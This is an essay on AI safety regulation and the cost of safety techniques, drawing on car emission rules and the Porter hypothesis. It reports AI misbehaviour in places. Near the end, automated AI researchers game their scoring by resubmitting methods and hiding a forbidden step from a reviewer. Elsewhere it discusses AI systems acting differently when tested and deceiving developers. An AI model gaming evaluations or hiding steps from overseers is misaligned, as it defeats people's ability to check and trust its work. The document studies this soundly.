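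According to the D.C. Circuit, many experts in the early 1970s thought that only a new type of engine could solve the pollution problem. Congress had expected the law to push carmakers into studying alternatives, but the carmakers had invested billions in the existing engine and concentrated on converters. The experts were too pessimistic about add-ons like these. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, and most still burn petrol. But converters cannot remove carbon dioxide, the main product of burning petrol, so relying on them left that harm for later governments to deal with.

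If a mandate only requires AI systems to be safer, companies will probably add filters and monitors to agents for the same reasons. These could work well against misuse and ordinary accidents, but they would do much less to make non-agentic designs competitive, and any risk from agents that no filter can catch would remain.

### Predicted and actual costs

Companies' complaints about the car standards suggest that governments should discount what an industry says about the cost of regulation. Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers' forecasts of emission-control costs tended to be too high, while regulators' were usually too low, though by a smaller margin.

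*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared official cost forecasts with later estimates for more than two dozen environmental and workplace-safety rules, mostly American. Forecasts of total cost were more often too high than too low. But for ordinary rules from the EPA and the workplace-safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as they were too high.

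A rule can cost less in total than forecast even when each installation costs more than predicted. Suppose an agency expects 1,000 factories to install a filter at $1 million each, for a total of $1 billion. If only 700 do so, at $1.1 million each, the total is $770 million, and the forecast was 30% too high. The rule cost less partly because it achieved less than expected, since some factories did not comply or did not need the filter.

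Estimates of unit costs were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. Sulphur dioxide permits, for example, sold for far less than most forecasters had predicted. Innovation in scrubbers was one cause, but cheaper rail transport had also made low-sulphur coal affordable at many power stations.

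The comparison covers only rules whose costs someone later measured. It also leaves out proposals that governments abandoned as too expensive, some of which may really have been too expensive. An AI developer's claim that a safety requirement would be ruinous still deserves scepticism, but a government should not assume that innovation will always make the requirement cheap.

### How mandates fail

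A deadline has little effect if companies expect the government to abandon it. In 1970 the American road-safety agency ordered carmakers to fit "passive" protection for front-seat passengers by July 1973, and it had airbags in mind. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. No large American manufacturer made airbags standard until Chrysler did in 1988.

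Lee and colleagues cite the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, who explain that companies had good reason to lobby the road-safety agency because it could postpone its own deadline. The EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, which made its deadlines more credible. Lee and colleagues think the technical difficulty of each device mattered too. The airbag rule seems to have stimulated research, since airbag patents increased with the cost of complying, but companies did not have to put the results into cars.

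A rule that applies only to new products can also encourage people to keep old ones. The D.C. Circuit worried that drivers would avoid expensive, sluggish 1975 models by keeping older cars that polluted more. Strict limits on new power stations gave utilities a reason to run old ones longer. An AI rule that covered only new models could have the same weakness if customers could keep using older ones with fewer safeguards.

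Companies can also pass the test without meeting the standard. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving the cars on ordinary roads.

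### What could replace the tailpipe test for AI?

Technology-forcing worked best for cars when companies faced a measurable target, a credible deadline and a market they could not give up. It also helped that a promising technology already existed and that independent suppliers could profit from improving it. AI policy would have difficulty meeting several of these conditions, especially the need for a measurable target.

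In a tailpipe test, an inspector runs a car through a fixed driving schedule and measures how many grams of each pollutant it emits. Anyone with the equipment can repeat the test, and a lower reading means less pollution.

The closest equivalent for AI is the rate at which a system fails on a standard set of tasks. To test a filter, a regulator could mix dangerous actions into an agent's work and count how many the filter misses. If today's filters missed 10%, a 90% cut would mean missing no more than 1%. This kind of target could work for harms common enough to count.

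Rare failures are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in n tasks, a tester needs about 3n consecutive tasks without a failure, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tasks. Even at that rate, a product that handles a billion tasks a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is unlikely when testing for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

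An AI system might also behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do this deliberately, but an AI system might learn it in training without anyone at the company intending it. Monitoring real use, as the West Virginia researchers did, would help with frequent failures, but it would be too late for one that causes a catastrophe the first time.

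For a system that only makes predictions, such as Scientist AI, a regulator could measure calibration. Of the events to which the system gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. Calibration is easy to test on questions whose answers people eventually learn, but the test doesn't show whether the system is accurate about questions nobody can check. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the system would be if someone used it to build an agent.

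The alternative is to regulate the design itself, for example by forbidding an AI system from taking certain actions without a person's approval. Inspectors could more easily check which tools a system can use than estimate its chance of causing a catastrophe. But Lee and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to go beyond a technology that regulators have specified. A design rule would also require regulators to know in advance which design is safer, whereas the car standards let companies find out what worked.

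A credible deadline is also hard to set for AI because developers release new models every few months. Carmakers in the 1970s planned new models five to seven years ahead, so the 1970 law gave them roughly one product cycle. A five-year deadline for AI could apply to systems very different from those legislators had in mind, while a deadline of a few months may be too short to train a new design from scratch. Carlson and Burtraw argue in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* that climate policy needs to be durable but able to adapt to new information. AI policy does too, but developers can lobby for a delay whenever a rule is open to revision.

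A delay could also do more harm with AI than it did with cars. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that suspending the car standards for a year would have only a small effect on total pollution, because existing limits had already cut hydrocarbons from new cars by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69%. Governments could therefore wait for the catalyst with little risk. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, that catastrophe might happen during a year's delay in making the system safer.

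Finally, no large carmaker could afford to give up the American market, and California's market was large enough to influence designs sold elsewhere. Power stations can't move away from their customers. But an AI developer can withhold a product from one country and sell it in others, and people can often reach a foreign service over the internet or download a model and run it themselves. A mandate would therefore need to cover a market worth more to developers than the cost of compliance, and apply to imported services as well as domestic ones.

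## The Porter hypothesis and whether regulation can pay for itself

Emission controls usually cost less than carmakers had predicted, but car buyers still had to pay for them. In a 1991 essay for *Scientific American*, the Harvard business professor Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. Until then, nearly all economists had assumed that such rules reduce profits, according to *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013). If Porter was right, and AI resembles the industries he had in mind, a safety rule could eventually leave developers better off.

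### Savings that companies overlook

In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that a well-designed standard can trigger innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of complying. They expect this to happen often because pollution is usually a sign of waste. A factory that releases a chemical has paid for material it did not use, and may pay again to store or treat it.

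One of their examples is Dow Chemical, which cleaned acid gas with caustic soda and left the wastewater to evaporate in ponds. When regulators made it close some of the ponds, Dow redesigned the process to wash the gas with water first. It then needed less caustic soda and could reuse part of the waste. The change cost $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year, so it paid for itself in under six weeks.

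Some of their examples are weaker. 3M spent $60,000 at a tablet-coating plant to replace a solvent with a water-based liquid. The change saved $15,000 a year in solvent and meant 3M didn't have to buy $180,000 of pollution-control equipment. But presumably 3M would have bought that equipment only because of the rules. Without them, the solvent savings would have taken four years to cover the cost of the change. The innovation made compliance much cheaper, but it's less clear that the rules left 3M better off.

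Porter and van der Linde think companies miss savings because managers have limited attention, incomplete information and personal incentives that differ from the company's. One chemical producer thought it had 40 waste streams until an audit found 497. Companies that joined Green Lights, a voluntary EPA programme, agreed to look for ways to use less electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting improvements they reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining.

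Green Lights is good evidence that companies overlook savings, but weaker evidence for regulation, because it was voluntary and offered advice. If the problem is ignorance, a government may be able to solve it by publishing information.

Porter and van der Linde also argue that a strict rule can cost a company less than a lax one. Suppose a factory can meet a lax limit with a $1 million filter that saves nothing, while a strict limit forces it to spend $5 million on a new process that saves $6 million in materials. The lax rule costs the company $1 million, and the strict one earns it $1 million. But a strict rule doesn't guarantee a redesign. The 1970 car standards were very strict, yet most manufacturers met them by adding a catalyst to their existing engines.

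### Weak, strong and narrow versions

People who argue about the Porter hypothesis often mean different things by it. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, divided it into three versions, and most later researchers have adopted that division.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis is that regulation stimulates certain kinds of innovation. A company that has to comply will look for cheaper ways to do so, but will still be worse off than without the rule. The strong version is that a new rule pushes companies to find improvements that more than repay the cost of complying. The narrow version is that regulation stimulates innovation only if it sets a goal and lets companies decide how to reach it.

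Suppose a rule would cost a company $10 million a year with existing technology, and research reduces the cost to $6 million. The weak version is then true, but the strong version is false. If the new technology also saves $8 million a year in materials, the company gains $2 million a year, and the strong version is also true.

The weak version would reduce the alignment tax, while the strong version would eliminate it. The difference affects how long a rule has to last. Developers will keep a safer method after the government repeals the rule if it earns money once they have learned to use it, but they have a reason to drop it if it has only become less expensive.

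### Would companies have found the savings anyway?

The best-known critics are Palmer, Oates and Portney, three economists then at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995), they argue from economic theory and cost data that regulation saves companies enough to cover its cost only in special cases. A company that could save $2.4 million a year by spending $250,000 would normally do so without being told to.

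They were not impressed by the list of examples, because they thought it would be easy to find some companies that had benefited among the hundreds of thousands regulated in the United States. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that they contacted Dow and three other companies from the list, and officials at each said that environmental protection was a significant net cost. For the country as a whole, spending on pollution control came to $102 billion in 1992, while the estimated savings were less than $2 billion.

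Porter and van der Linde object that figures like these leave out benefits that are hard to measure, such as better products. The objection is fair, but regulation would have paid for itself only if the true savings were more than fifty times the recorded ones.

Ambec and Barla also point out that even if companies do overlook savings, officials may be no better at finding them. This is less of a problem for a rule that sets a limit and leaves the method to the company's engineers, as the car standards did.

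Economists have since proposed several reasons why profitable improvements might remain undiscovered, some of which concern managers. In one model that Ambec and colleagues describe, a manager keeps postponing a worthwhile investment because the cost comes now and the benefit later, until a rule sets a deadline. In another, managers exaggerate the cost of new technology to get more money from the company's owners, and regulation makes this harder.

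Other explanations hold even if every company is well managed. One is that competitors benefit from each other's research. Suppose five companies could each run a $10 million research project, and each project would save all five companies $4 million apiece. A company that acts alone loses $6 million. If all five run a project, each spends $10 million and saves $20 million. A rule that makes them all do the research therefore leaves each company $10 million richer, even though none would have started voluntarily.

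This argument applies quite well to AI safety research, because developers often publish it and rivals can copy it. But it requires the five projects to discover different things. If they all find the same thing, the rule makes each company spend $10 million to save $4 million.

Being regulated first can also give companies an advantage. Germany introduced recycling standards before most other countries, and Porter and van der Linde say this gave German companies a lead in products with less packaging. They accept that companies gain this advantage only if other countries adopt similar rules. American companies gained little from their expertise in cleaning up abandoned waste sites under American law if no other country required such thorough cleaning. A country that mandated a safer AI design would be similarly unsure whether its developers were ahead of the market or just paying more than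 their competitors.

Finally, regulation can raise profits without any innovation. If a limit on pollution forces companies to produce less, or makes it harder for new competitors to enter, prices rise and established companies may earn more. *A note on the generality of the Porter Hypothesis* finds that regulation can plausibly benefit regulated companies once an economic model accounts for who gains and who loses. But profits that come from higher prices don't mean the technology has become cheaper. An expensive AI licence could similarly protect large developers from competition without reducing the alignment tax.

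### Research spending, patents and profits

Jaffe and Palmer used data from the mid-1970s to 1991 to test whether American manufacturing industries did more research after the cost of complying with environmental rules rose. They followed each industry over time and found that a 1% rise in compliance spending was followed by a rise of about 0.15% in research spending. At that rate, a doubling of compliance spending would be followed by a rise of about 11% in research spending. Industries with high compliance costs did less research than others, but this comparison is misleading because heavy industries such as metals pollute more and also tend to do less research for other reasons.

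The relationship varied widely among the 24 industries. It was clearly positive in a third of them and clearly negative in one, fabricated metal products. Jaffe and Palmer also found no detectable effect on the number of patents. They couldn't tell whether the extra research had made companies more creative or had diverted money from more profitable projects.

Studies that count only environmental patents have more consistent results. Ambec and colleagues cite eight besides Jaffe and Palmer's, including two that covered sulphur dioxide controls and car emissions, and all found that stricter regulation was associated with more innovation. Patents for other inventions may have obscured this effect in Jaffe and Palmer's totals. The evidence for the weak version is therefore fairly strong, although it doesn't show how much the inventions reduced costs.

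The strong version has less support. Most of the early studies in Ambec and colleagues' review found that regulation reduced productivity, but some later ones found an increase. Oil refineries around Los Angeles, for example, were more productive than those elsewhere in the United States despite stricter air-pollution rules.

In the most complete test, which used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries, Lanoie and colleagues (2011) found that companies facing stricter rules innovated more, and that this innovation improved their business performance. However, the rules also had a larger, direct negative effect on performance, so innovation offset only part of what regulation cost companies. The survey measured how strict companies thought the rules were, and companies that struggle to comply may well describe the same rules as stricter.

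Many studies may also measure the effects of regulation too soon. An earlier study by Lanoie and others followed 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec for several years after rules tightened. Productivity fell in the first year and rose slightly in the second. Gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the initial loss, especially in industries with strong outside competition. This is the most favorable result for the strong version of the hypothesis, but Ambec and colleagues knew of no other study that had measured the effect over such a long period.

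The success stories and the disappointing averages can both be accurate, because, as the economist David Popp has suggested, the returns to research are very uneven. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million to comply, nine recover $100,000 each through innovation, and one recovers $3 million. A case study of the tenth company would correctly report a $2 million profit, but together the companies have lost $6.1 million. A government that based its AI policy on a list of successful techniques could easily overlook such losses.

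Morgenstern, who helped compare the predicted and actual costs of regulations, reached a similar conclusion. He thinks reducing pollution can help with other parts of production, but his research does not fully support the idea that standards more than repay their cost.

Reasonable evidence supports the narrow version of the hypothesis, though economists had preferred flexible rules long before Porter. In the 2011 survey, companies innovated more under standards that specified a result than under those that specified a technology. When Sweden began charging large combustion plants for nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992, 114 plants cut their emissions substantially at little or no cost, mainly through learning and new technology. Like tradable permits, a charge rewards companies for cutting emissions further than a fixed standard would require.

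The weak version holds up, and flexible rules probably stimulate more innovation than rigid ones. The strong version is true of some companies but doubtful in general. Regulation can still be worthwhile even if it doesn't pay for itself. As Palmer and colleagues argue, environmental programmes have to justify their costs by their benefits to society, and an AI safety rule could do the same if it prevented serious harm.

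### Training on human feedback

The main AI example of safety work that pays for itself is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* says that researchers originally developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous, and that companies then adopted it widely because it made models much better at tasks and conversation. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in 2022 that its alignment training made large models more capable.

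This is evidence that safety research can lead to better products, but not that regulation can. No law required companies to train their models on human feedback. They adopted the method because it was profitable, as Palmer and colleagues would have predicted. The lesson for policy may be that governments could fund alignment research whose commercial value companies have not yet noticed.

The method also improves whatever the raters reward, which may not be safety. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside tester named Nathan Labenz tried a version trained only to be helpful and found it "totally amoral". When he asked how to slow down AI progress, it suggested targeted assassination. Training for helpfulness alone had not made the model safe. OpenAI trained the public version to avoid such answers, and it had a commercial reason to do so because they would have embarrassed the company.

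The clean-energy post's other examples vary in their relevance to safety. Aligner is a small model that corrects a larger model's answers, reportedly making them more helpful and honest and less harmful. Developers can add it without retraining the larger model, so one corrector can serve several systems. Step-KTO improves a model's mathematics by giving it feedback on whether each step of its reasoning is correct, which could also make its reasoning easier to check.

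A third technique has a model generate many possible answers, combine them and refine the best. This greatly improves the model's planning, but it's hard to see why it would make the model safer. Like a subsidy, a list of successes can attract ordinary capabilities research relabeled as safety research.

### Alignment windfalls

Some supporters of this approach use the term "alignment windfall" for an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful future AI and to increase its profits within three to twelve months.

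The argument for seeking windfalls resembles Porter's. Start-ups are good at finding profitable ideas, but they mostly make small improvements to what already works and don't know every option. If researchers find a safer method that also sells and show companies that it does, companies will adopt it out of self-interest. Governments can help by making unsafe methods more expensive.

A developer building an AI research assistant for scientists could train one large model to produce a whole answer, or divide the work into small steps that a person can check, such as finding relevant studies and extracting their results. Scientists risk their reputations when they rely on the answer, so they may pay more for a process they can inspect. The same transparency makes it harder for the system to go wrong unnoticed.

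A non-agentic design such as Scientist AI might also produce a windfall. A developer could sell the system's probability estimates to banks or scientists, and the revenue would help pay for a second product that uses much the same system to judge whether an agent's next action is likely to cause harm.

### Protection that customers cannot see

In each example, the developer earns money from reliability that customers can notice, but protection against a rare disaster is much harder to sell.

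Suppose a customer gives an AI system 10,000 tasks a year. If better training cuts ordinary mistakes from 5% to 2.5%, the customer sees 250 fewer mistakes a year and may pay for the improvement. Suppose another technique reduces the chance of a catastrophe from one in 100 billion tasks to one in a trillion. Even without it, the customer would expect to cause only one catastrophe every 10 million years, so they have no way of noticing the difference. But if a million customers use the system this much, the expected time between catastrophes rises from 10 years to 100. The second technique could therefore be worth far more to society than the first and still earn the developer nothing.

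Porter and van der Linde's reasoning helps explain the difference. They expect savings because pollution is waste. An AI system's ordinary mistakes are wasteful too, since a false answer uses up computing power and the customer's time. But a dangerous system isn't necessarily inefficient. If an agent deceives its developers because this helps it reach a goal, the problem may be that it pursues the goal too effectively.

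Pollution control has a similar exception. The economist Richard Schmalensee pointed out that nitrogen oxides often come from engines and furnaces that burn fuel efficiently, so reducing them doesn't necessarily save fuel. Porter and van der Linde dismissed this as an anomaly, but such cases could be the norm for catastrophic AI risks. The clean-energy post acknowledges part of the problem, noting that better capabilities can give a model more ways to get around human oversight.

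Some techniques, such as tools for examining a model's internal calculations, might still help developers both fix everyday faults and detect deception. But a company that pays for these tools to fix everyday faults will probably improve them for that purpose first, and nobody knows how well they would then work on a model that was hiding something.

A government could try to make hidden protection more visible. Ambec and colleagues explain that when customers can't tell clean products from dirty ones, fierce competition can leave only dirty products on the market, but a trustworthy label can prevent this. The German government's Blue Angel label, introduced in 1977, is a successful example. After it became available for oil and gas heaters, their energy efficiency improved and emissions of several pollutants fell by more than 30%.

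An inspector can measure what comes out of a heater, but when the risk is a catastrophe that has never happened, a label could only certify precautions, such as independent monitoring of an agent's actions. Developers would have a reason to find cheaper ways of monitoring, as the weak version of the hypothesis predicts. But customers would still gain little from the protection themselves, so many would probably buy the unlabelled system if it were cheaper and legal.

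## How the measured cost of AI safety techniques has changed

If research, experience or regulation is shrinking the alignment tax, later measurements should be lower than earlier ones, but researchers have rarely measured the same safety technique twice in a comparable way. The clearest case of a decline is a filter that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run Claude in early 2025, and about 1% a year later. The evidence is much weaker for AI systems that developers have to build differently from the start.

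### The running cost of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers. Each is an AI model trained on examples based on a written set of rules to estimate whether a conversation is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced them, reports that they made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19. Anthropic's post about the same research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that a prototype refused far more and used more computing power. The later filters used less computing power partly because they were built on a smaller version of Claude.

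Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in three steps and compared each version with the 2025 design.

| Version | Extra computing power (2025 design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
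| Small filter first, larger filter for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first step gave better protection but raised the cost by half. In the second step, a small filter read everything and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. This version cost 5.4 times less than the first. Even without the small filter, an updated large filter and more efficient software would have cut the cost threefold.

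The third step replaced the small filter with a linear probe. As Claude writes an answer, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. This adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

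The small filter had accounted for 77% of the previous version's cost. The probe removed that cost and passed on only 5.5% of the traffic, which nearly halved the remaining cost. Together, these changes explain the eightfold saving in the last row.

The figures for extra computing power, 23.7% for the 2025 design and 1% for the final version, can be roughly compared. The final version uses 3.5% as much extra computing power as the 2025 design, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, close to the 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But the versions protected different Claude models, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the computing power a larger model uses. Anthropic also made all the measurements itself.

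The refusal rates are less comparable. Cunningham and colleagues' table gives the 2025 design a rate of 0.073%, so the new rate of 0.05% is a like-for-like fall of about a third. They contrast the new rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which would imply a fall of 87%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

Protection doesn't seem to have got worse. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final version, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the 2025 design, though one is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

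Most of the saving therefore came from research on the filter, and some came from better small models and software. Cheaper chips would not have changed the percentage. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to do this research, since customers notice higher prices and pointless refusals.

### Performance lost to safety training

Researchers began measuring lost performance before they measured running costs. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of the alignment tax in language models to Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT on human feedback made it worse than GPT-3 at some reading and translation tests. Mixing ordinary text back into the training removed most of the loss. Anthropic reported the same year that similar training improved the performance of large models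 but reduced that of small ones.

A later study by Lin and colleagues found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tested was merging the parameters of different versions of a model. A slight loss still remained, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

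The problem then returned with reasoning models, which work through a question at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with one of two sets of example answers. Answers in the first set refused immediately, while those in the second reasoned about the question before responding. The researchers then tested the model on mathematics and science problems, and on 1,000 new harmful questions.

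| Version of the model | Average score on reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned answers | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals made the model very safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on reasoned answers lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points, but left it giving harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original model. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so almost all of the safety tax was lost performance.

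The results varied between models. Training on reasoned answers lowered a DeepSeek model's score on a graduate-level science test by only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect the drop was small because another DeepSeek model had written those answers, so they resembled what the model already produced. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the same test and became no safer.

Several groups have since tried to reduce this loss. Some write better training examples, while others freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that selects moderately difficult examples and rewards the model for answers that software can check. It also defines the safety tax on reasoning. If J₀ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J is its performance afterwards, the tax amounts to

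T = max(0, J₀ − J)

For s1.1-32B, T is 30.9 points with immediate refusals and 7.1 with reasoned answers.

This definition compares a model only with the same model before safety training, so a model could have a safety tax of zero and still perform worse than a rival. T also leaves out how much safety the training achieved, so training that does nothing has a tax of zero. A lower figure in a later paper, for a different model and different tests, therefore doesn't show that models can now be made safe with less loss of performance. To show that, researchers would need to start from the same model, reach the same level of safety with an old and a new method, and compare the losses.

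### Models designed to be understood

Ordinary language models are hard to inspect because each artificial neuron typically takes part in many unrelated computations. Some researchers therefore train models whose workings are easier to follow. Because this changes how the model is built, it tests whether a rebuilt design can become cheap better than a filter does.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the connections between neurons to zero. In the sparsest models, about one connection in 1,000 remained. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that performed equally well. People could trace how these parts worked, though each of the paper's three examples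 took a researcher about a day.

These sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues listed several possible ways to reduce this, such as software designed for sparse connections and better methods for reviving neurons that stop responding during training. But they doubted that sparse models would ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

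If the cost followed an experience curve, falling 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, closing a hundredfold gap would take almost 21 doublings, or a 1.6-million-fold increase in cumulative output. The gap shows little sign of closing yet. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on interpreting AI, sparse training still requires substantially more computing power. Keeping a model understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections also remains difficult. The evidence for the benefits has improved more than the cost has. For example, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret many of the remaining connections one at a time.

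Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a tiny model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block activate for any one token. An AI judge read a short description of each neuron and predicted when it would activate. The judge was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model and 50% for guessing. The sparse model predicted text as well as the ordinary one, but its processing blocks had to be eight times as wide to do so.

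Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger models could avoid much of this extra computation by computing only part of a wide layer at a time, as many commercial models do. Their figure is much lower than 100, but it measures width rather than computing power and comes from a different kind of sparsity, so it isn't a later measurement of the penalty Gao and colleagues found.

The company Guide Labs reports a much smaller penalty for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Just before the model chooses its next words, it passes its internal state through a module that represents the state as a combination of concepts, many of which people have named. Users can see which concepts contributed to an answer and strengthen or suppress them.

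The concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Doubling a model's width doubles the size of the concept module but roughly quadruples the size of each ordinary layer, so the module's share shrinks as models get wider, even if developers don't get better at building it.

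Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module, since the models also differed in other ways. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that the penalty from adding it was small and did not grow with scale. In the smallest models, however, the module was larger than the rest of the model, which makes the trend harder to interpret. The 4% also excludes the work of labelling more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts.

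Sparse training aims to let people follow a model's computation, whereas Steerling-8B explains its output in terms of concepts after an ordinary network has done most of the processing. Because the two methods make different things understandable, their figures don't show that the penalty has fallen from a hundredfold to 4%.

Developers may also be able to make an existing model sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that simplifies a trained model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, while trying to preserve performance. Developers would keep the benefit of ordinary training, as with an add-on. But the simplified model used partly different internal pathways, so an explanation of the simplified model might not apply to the original.

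### Machine-checked proofs

The best-known figures for the effort of proving software correct predate modern AI. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported that it took about 20 person-years to prove that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. About nine of those person-years went into reusable tools and methods. They estimated that proving a similar system correct would take six person-years, but had not tested this.

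AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks automatically. This could reduce the labour of proof much further, but someone still has to write the specification. If the specification takes one person-year and the proof takes six, eliminating the proof labour reduces the total by 86%. If the specification takes ten person-years, the reduction is only 38%. A falling cost per theorem is therefore a poor measure of progress towards provably safe AI. A better measure would be the change, between two dates, in the full cost of proving the same safety property for similar AI systems.

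### AI systems that do safety research

AI could also lower the cost of discovering safety methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published with Anthropic in August, tested this by assigning copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small open models. The problems included deception, invented facts and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

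For each problem, four copies of Claude first surveyed earlier research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a description of it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. For each test, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

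share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to help on every test to score above zero. With two tests, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 20%, while closing 50% of one and none of the other gives zero.

Several rules made it harder to get a high score without fixing the problem. The automated researchers could not see the test questions or train the model to imitate a stronger one. The program also rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop in the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, though methods that caused smaller losses could still pass.

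The automated researchers reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the researchers had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Starting them from a human idea made no difference to their performance.

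Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Running five of them for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of one person's work. The $128 excludes the processors used for training and the work of building the tests.

The comparison also favours the automated researchers because the people could not see their results and try again, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Luck probably inflates that figure. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, AI systems search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

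In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best result was 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method that achieved this used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the same ten problems.

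These experiments are good evidence that AI can make the search for a method, which is one part of the alignment tax, much cheaper. They don't show how much a safer model costs to run. They also don't show how costs change over time, because they compare AI with people at only one date.

Short experiments were also essential. One automated researcher can fit 96 30-minute training runs into 48 hours. If a problem appeared only after an AI agent had worked for three days, 96 runs would take more than nine months. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Cotton-Barratt gave much the same reason for expecting AI to automate capabilities research first.

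Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. In about two-thirds of the cases, the automated researcher resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others tried to copy the format of a test or hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. More determined cheating might be harder to catch.

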